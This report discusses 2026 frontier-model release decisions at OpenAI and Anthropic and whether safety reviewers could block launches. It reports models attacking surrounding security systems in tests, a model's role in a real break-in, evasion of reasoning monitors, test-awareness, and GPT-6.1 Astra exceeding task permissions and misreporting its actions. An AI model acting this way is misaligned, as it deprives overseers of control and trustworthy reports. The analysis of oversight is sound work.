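The company gave up sales to the general public for about two months. The restriction probably cost less than it first appears, because those partners were also valuable customers and a very large model is expensive to run for everyone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's head of product management, Dianne Penn, who described the public release in June as "deliberately more conservative". She was publicly defending a safety measure that would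 annoy some customers, which is the attitude advocates of embedded review hope for from product managers.

### The slowing of Astra

Astra was the first flagship model visibly slowed by one of OpenAI's written danger thresholds. OpenAI based its August 2026 warning about the model's hacking ability on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and published it the day after reaching its conclusion. The company paused some work on Astra and increased testing of whether its safeguards were strong enough for such a model.

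OpenAI paused training for two weeks after July's break-in at Hugging Face. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in (Fortune, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the models added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

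Further tests supported the initial worry. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so the staff built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and cleared the model for release.

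OpenAI released the model to the public two days later as GPT-6 Astra, but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with known tricks for getting round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The staff also ran tests, based on the July incident, that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra never did.

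OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's monitors. At the end of September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported the unsanctioned attacks that Astra had carried out in simulations. The safeguards were real, but a sceptical reviewer could reasonably have asked for more time.

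Commercial pressure was strong throughout. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares. Days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the week Astra came out, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had not announced a release date before the slowdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many days it lost.

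Pressure from staff may have pushed OpenAI toward a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without one. If he is right, the possibility that they would resign gave researchers some influence that isn't written into any framework.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relied on the *Journal*.

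Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within the task it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately. Each fault makes the other more dangerous. If an agent tells the user that it deleted files it had no permission to touch, the user can try to restore them, but if it reports that everything went as planned, the user may not find out for weeks.

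The timing was embarrassing because OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to open the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the company would announce a new version of Astra there. Jackson dismissed the suspicion that OpenAI had cancelled the model to attract attention, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

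However, OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra more easily than in most months because customers already had a new flagship. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. OpenAI also kept the base model, the expensive product of pretraining, for later versions of GPT-6, so it gave up one way of finishing the model but kept most of its investment.

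Outside experts welcomed the decision but could not assess how OpenAI had reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. He warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might not remove the underlying fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

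### The successor

OpenAI kept releasing models after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model with the same version number. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the company confirmed the cancellation. For customers, the cancellation therefore meant a delay of a few weeks.

GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported similar results for the two models on most alignment tests in its system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores were a bad sign, because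 tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

In September OpenAI cancelled a model partly because it reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra did. In November it released a model that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. The two decisions may be consistent, since the later fault may have been much smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that there were fewer improper actions in simulated office work and that instructions in Codex substantially reduce the reporting omissions. To check whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the pass mark for each.

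The best-documented intervention in these releases came from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that works on biological risks. It got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. In one test, it asked the model to help evade the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that normally block such requests, to show how the model would behave without them, and the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an updated version refused every such request, even with the filters off.

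With the normal filters on, every version had refused these requests, so users would probably have been safe anyway. Still, SecureBio, which had no veto, found a fault, reported it within four days, and got it fixed before the launch. It helped that SecureBio had access to the model without its filters and that the fix was quick. The example is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the fix had taken three months.

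### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research would continue.

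Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he did not present it as a response to a reviewer's refusal. Anthropic's position had changed since August, when it argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. METR's critical review in October may have contributed to the change, as may the security work or a wish to encourage rivals to slow down too.

Delaying training has advantages over refusing a release at the end, because the company has not yet paid for the training run, nobody has a finished model to defend, and the safety staff have time to prepare tests. The pause on releases is more demanding, since Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters are good enough while its competitors keep selling. In early December it was too soon to know how the company would behave if the work took longer than expected.

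### Did any reviewer use a veto?

The companies announced all of the 2026 stops as company decisions, though the stops look like vetoes because the companies gave safety as the reason. OpenAI's statements on Astra in August used "we" throughout, and Altman defended the slowdown himself. Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 and may well have recommended it, but her explanation does not establish whether she could have insisted on it.

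What is publicly known about GPT-6.1 does not show whether its release was stopped by a veto, by advice the company accepted, or by a product decision. Jain's staff might have advised against the release and persuaded a reluctant chief executive. Product managers might equally have looked at the results and decided on their own that customers would not want an agent that exceeded its instructions and hid the fact. The board's Safety and Security Committee could legally have halted the release, though there is no public sign that it did.

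Evidence of a release veto in OpenAI's internal files would include a dated recommendation against release, a record of an executive with an interest in the launch arguing for going ahead, and a rule that prevented this executive from overriding the recommendation. Only the rule would distinguish a veto from good advice. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the chief executive the final decision, so the published rules suggest that safety review is advisory.

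Written standards may have mattered more than anyone's right to refuse. The Critical threshold gave OpenAI's staff a reason to slow Astra without having to win an argument about whether hacking ability was worrying. GPT-6.1 failed on behaviour, and the most relevant rule is probably the one OpenAI adopted after the sycophantic update, which says that deception can block a launch. If OpenAI applied that rule, its response to a fault in 2025 made it easier to stop a worse one 17 months later.

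Before launch, OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which it called "blocking", before staff could use the model internally. This is the closest thing to a default block in OpenAI's own account of these releases, and it resembles the way a drug warehouse quarantines stock until it is cleared. However, the evaluation governed use by employees, not customers, and it is unclear who at OpenAI could waive it.

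### GPT-6.1 and the case for separate units

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 about two months after it had reportedly divided the Preparedness team's work among other groups, which suggests that a company can stop a release without a separate safety unit. Events in 2024 also weaken the argument for separate units, because OpenAI had a dedicated Preparedness team when it squeezed the testing of GPT-4o into about a week. Bard's reviewers had their own specialist team too.

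But too much else had changed for the cancellation to show that embedding works better. OpenAI made its decision after a summer of public security failures, while politicians were watching. In July, members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. In an interview posted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year, saying that models were already hacking other companies. OpenAI had also made binding promises to two attorneys general, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers since August. If an executive had released GPT-6.1 and it had done damage in October, that executive would have had to explain why the company ignored its own test results.

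According to OpenAI, Jain still oversaw the separate risk leaders centrally, so its arrangement was closer to a mixed model than a purely embedded one.

Embedded reviewers' chances of stopping a release also depend on the kind of fault. An agent that exceeds its instructions or gives false reports harms customers directly, so a product manager has good commercial reasons to fix it, and embedded reviewers should find that argument comparatively easy to win. They would have a much harder time arguing against a model that worked well for every paying customer but slightly raised the chance that a stranger could make a biological weapon. GPT-6.1 is therefore a favourable test for embedded review, and it would be risky to assume that the same reviewers could have stopped a model whose dangers fell entirely on people other than its customers.

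The decision counts against the claim that a company that disperses its safety team can't stop anything. It is much weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do in a quieter year, if a rival were ahead and the company had not recently been embarrassed.

### The stops nobody announced

These cases do not show how often objections succeed, because they became public in different ways. Insiders told journalists about most of the releases that went ahead, while companies announced the stops or confirmed reports of them. Even OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 was first reported by a newspaper. A company may drop a model after a bad test result and never mention it, particularly if nobody outside knew the model existed.

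In a hypothetical example, reviewers at each of two companies object to ten releases in a year. The first company stops eight of them without announcing it and overrides the other two objections, one of which leaks. The second stops one release, announces it, and overrides nine objections, none of which leak. The public sees a scandal at the first company and a responsible decision at the second, so it will probably trust the second more, even though the first stopped more of the releases its reviewers objected to.

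Overruled objections also tend to become public later than stopped releases. A company can announce a stop the same day, but newspapers took about 18 months to report the Indian test, and a former employee testified about it later still. If an AI company overrode a reviewer in the autumn of 2026, the public might not hear of it until 2028. This lag may explain some of the apparent improvement from the earlier cases to the later ones.

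The change is probably at least partly real. None of the earlier companies accepted a loss like that of cancelling a flagship model a day before a developer conference, and OpenAI had publicly committed to blocking launches over behaviour. The change would be easier to judge if companies published how many releases their reviewers opposed each year and how many of those went ahead, even without naming the models.

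| Decision | Objection and evidence | Who decided | Commercial pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022: went ahead | None beforehand; the joint safety board had not seen it | Microsoft | Challenge to Google in search | Board approved it later; Bing's chatbot misbehaved after launch |
| Bard, March 2023: went ahead | Two reviewers feared harmful answers; their manager reportedly removed their recommendation | Google's senior leaders | ChatGPT and the new Bing | Limited launch, then wider release |
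| GPT-4o, May 2024: went ahead | Some staff thought the testing was rushed | OpenAI | Google's conference the next day | Disputed claims about the tests; a later lawsuit |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025: went ahead | Expert testers thought it felt off | OpenAI | Good results with users | Withdrawal within days; new launch rules |
| Open-weight model, July 2025: delayed | No named objector; the release could not be reversed | OpenAI; Altman announced it | Rival open-weight models | Release on 5 August after further testing |
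| Mythos Preview, April 2026: restricted | No named objector; it could exploit unknown software flaws | Anthropic | Lost public sales | Version with stronger safeguards in June |
| Astra, August 2026: slowed | No named objector; tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Rivals' launches and expected share listings | Release on 3 September with added safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: cancelled | Researchers; worse results on staying within a task and reporting accurately | OpenAI; Jain explained it | Developer conference the next day | Base model kept for later versions |
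| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: went ahead after a repair | SecureBio found that the model rarely refused one kind of request with filters off | OpenAI | Gap left by GPT-6.1 | Updated version refused them all; other weaknesses remained |
| Anthropic's next training run and new general releases, November 2026: paused | No named objector; security, alignment and misuse filters needed work | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Close race and a planned share listing | Training due to start in January; no date for releases |
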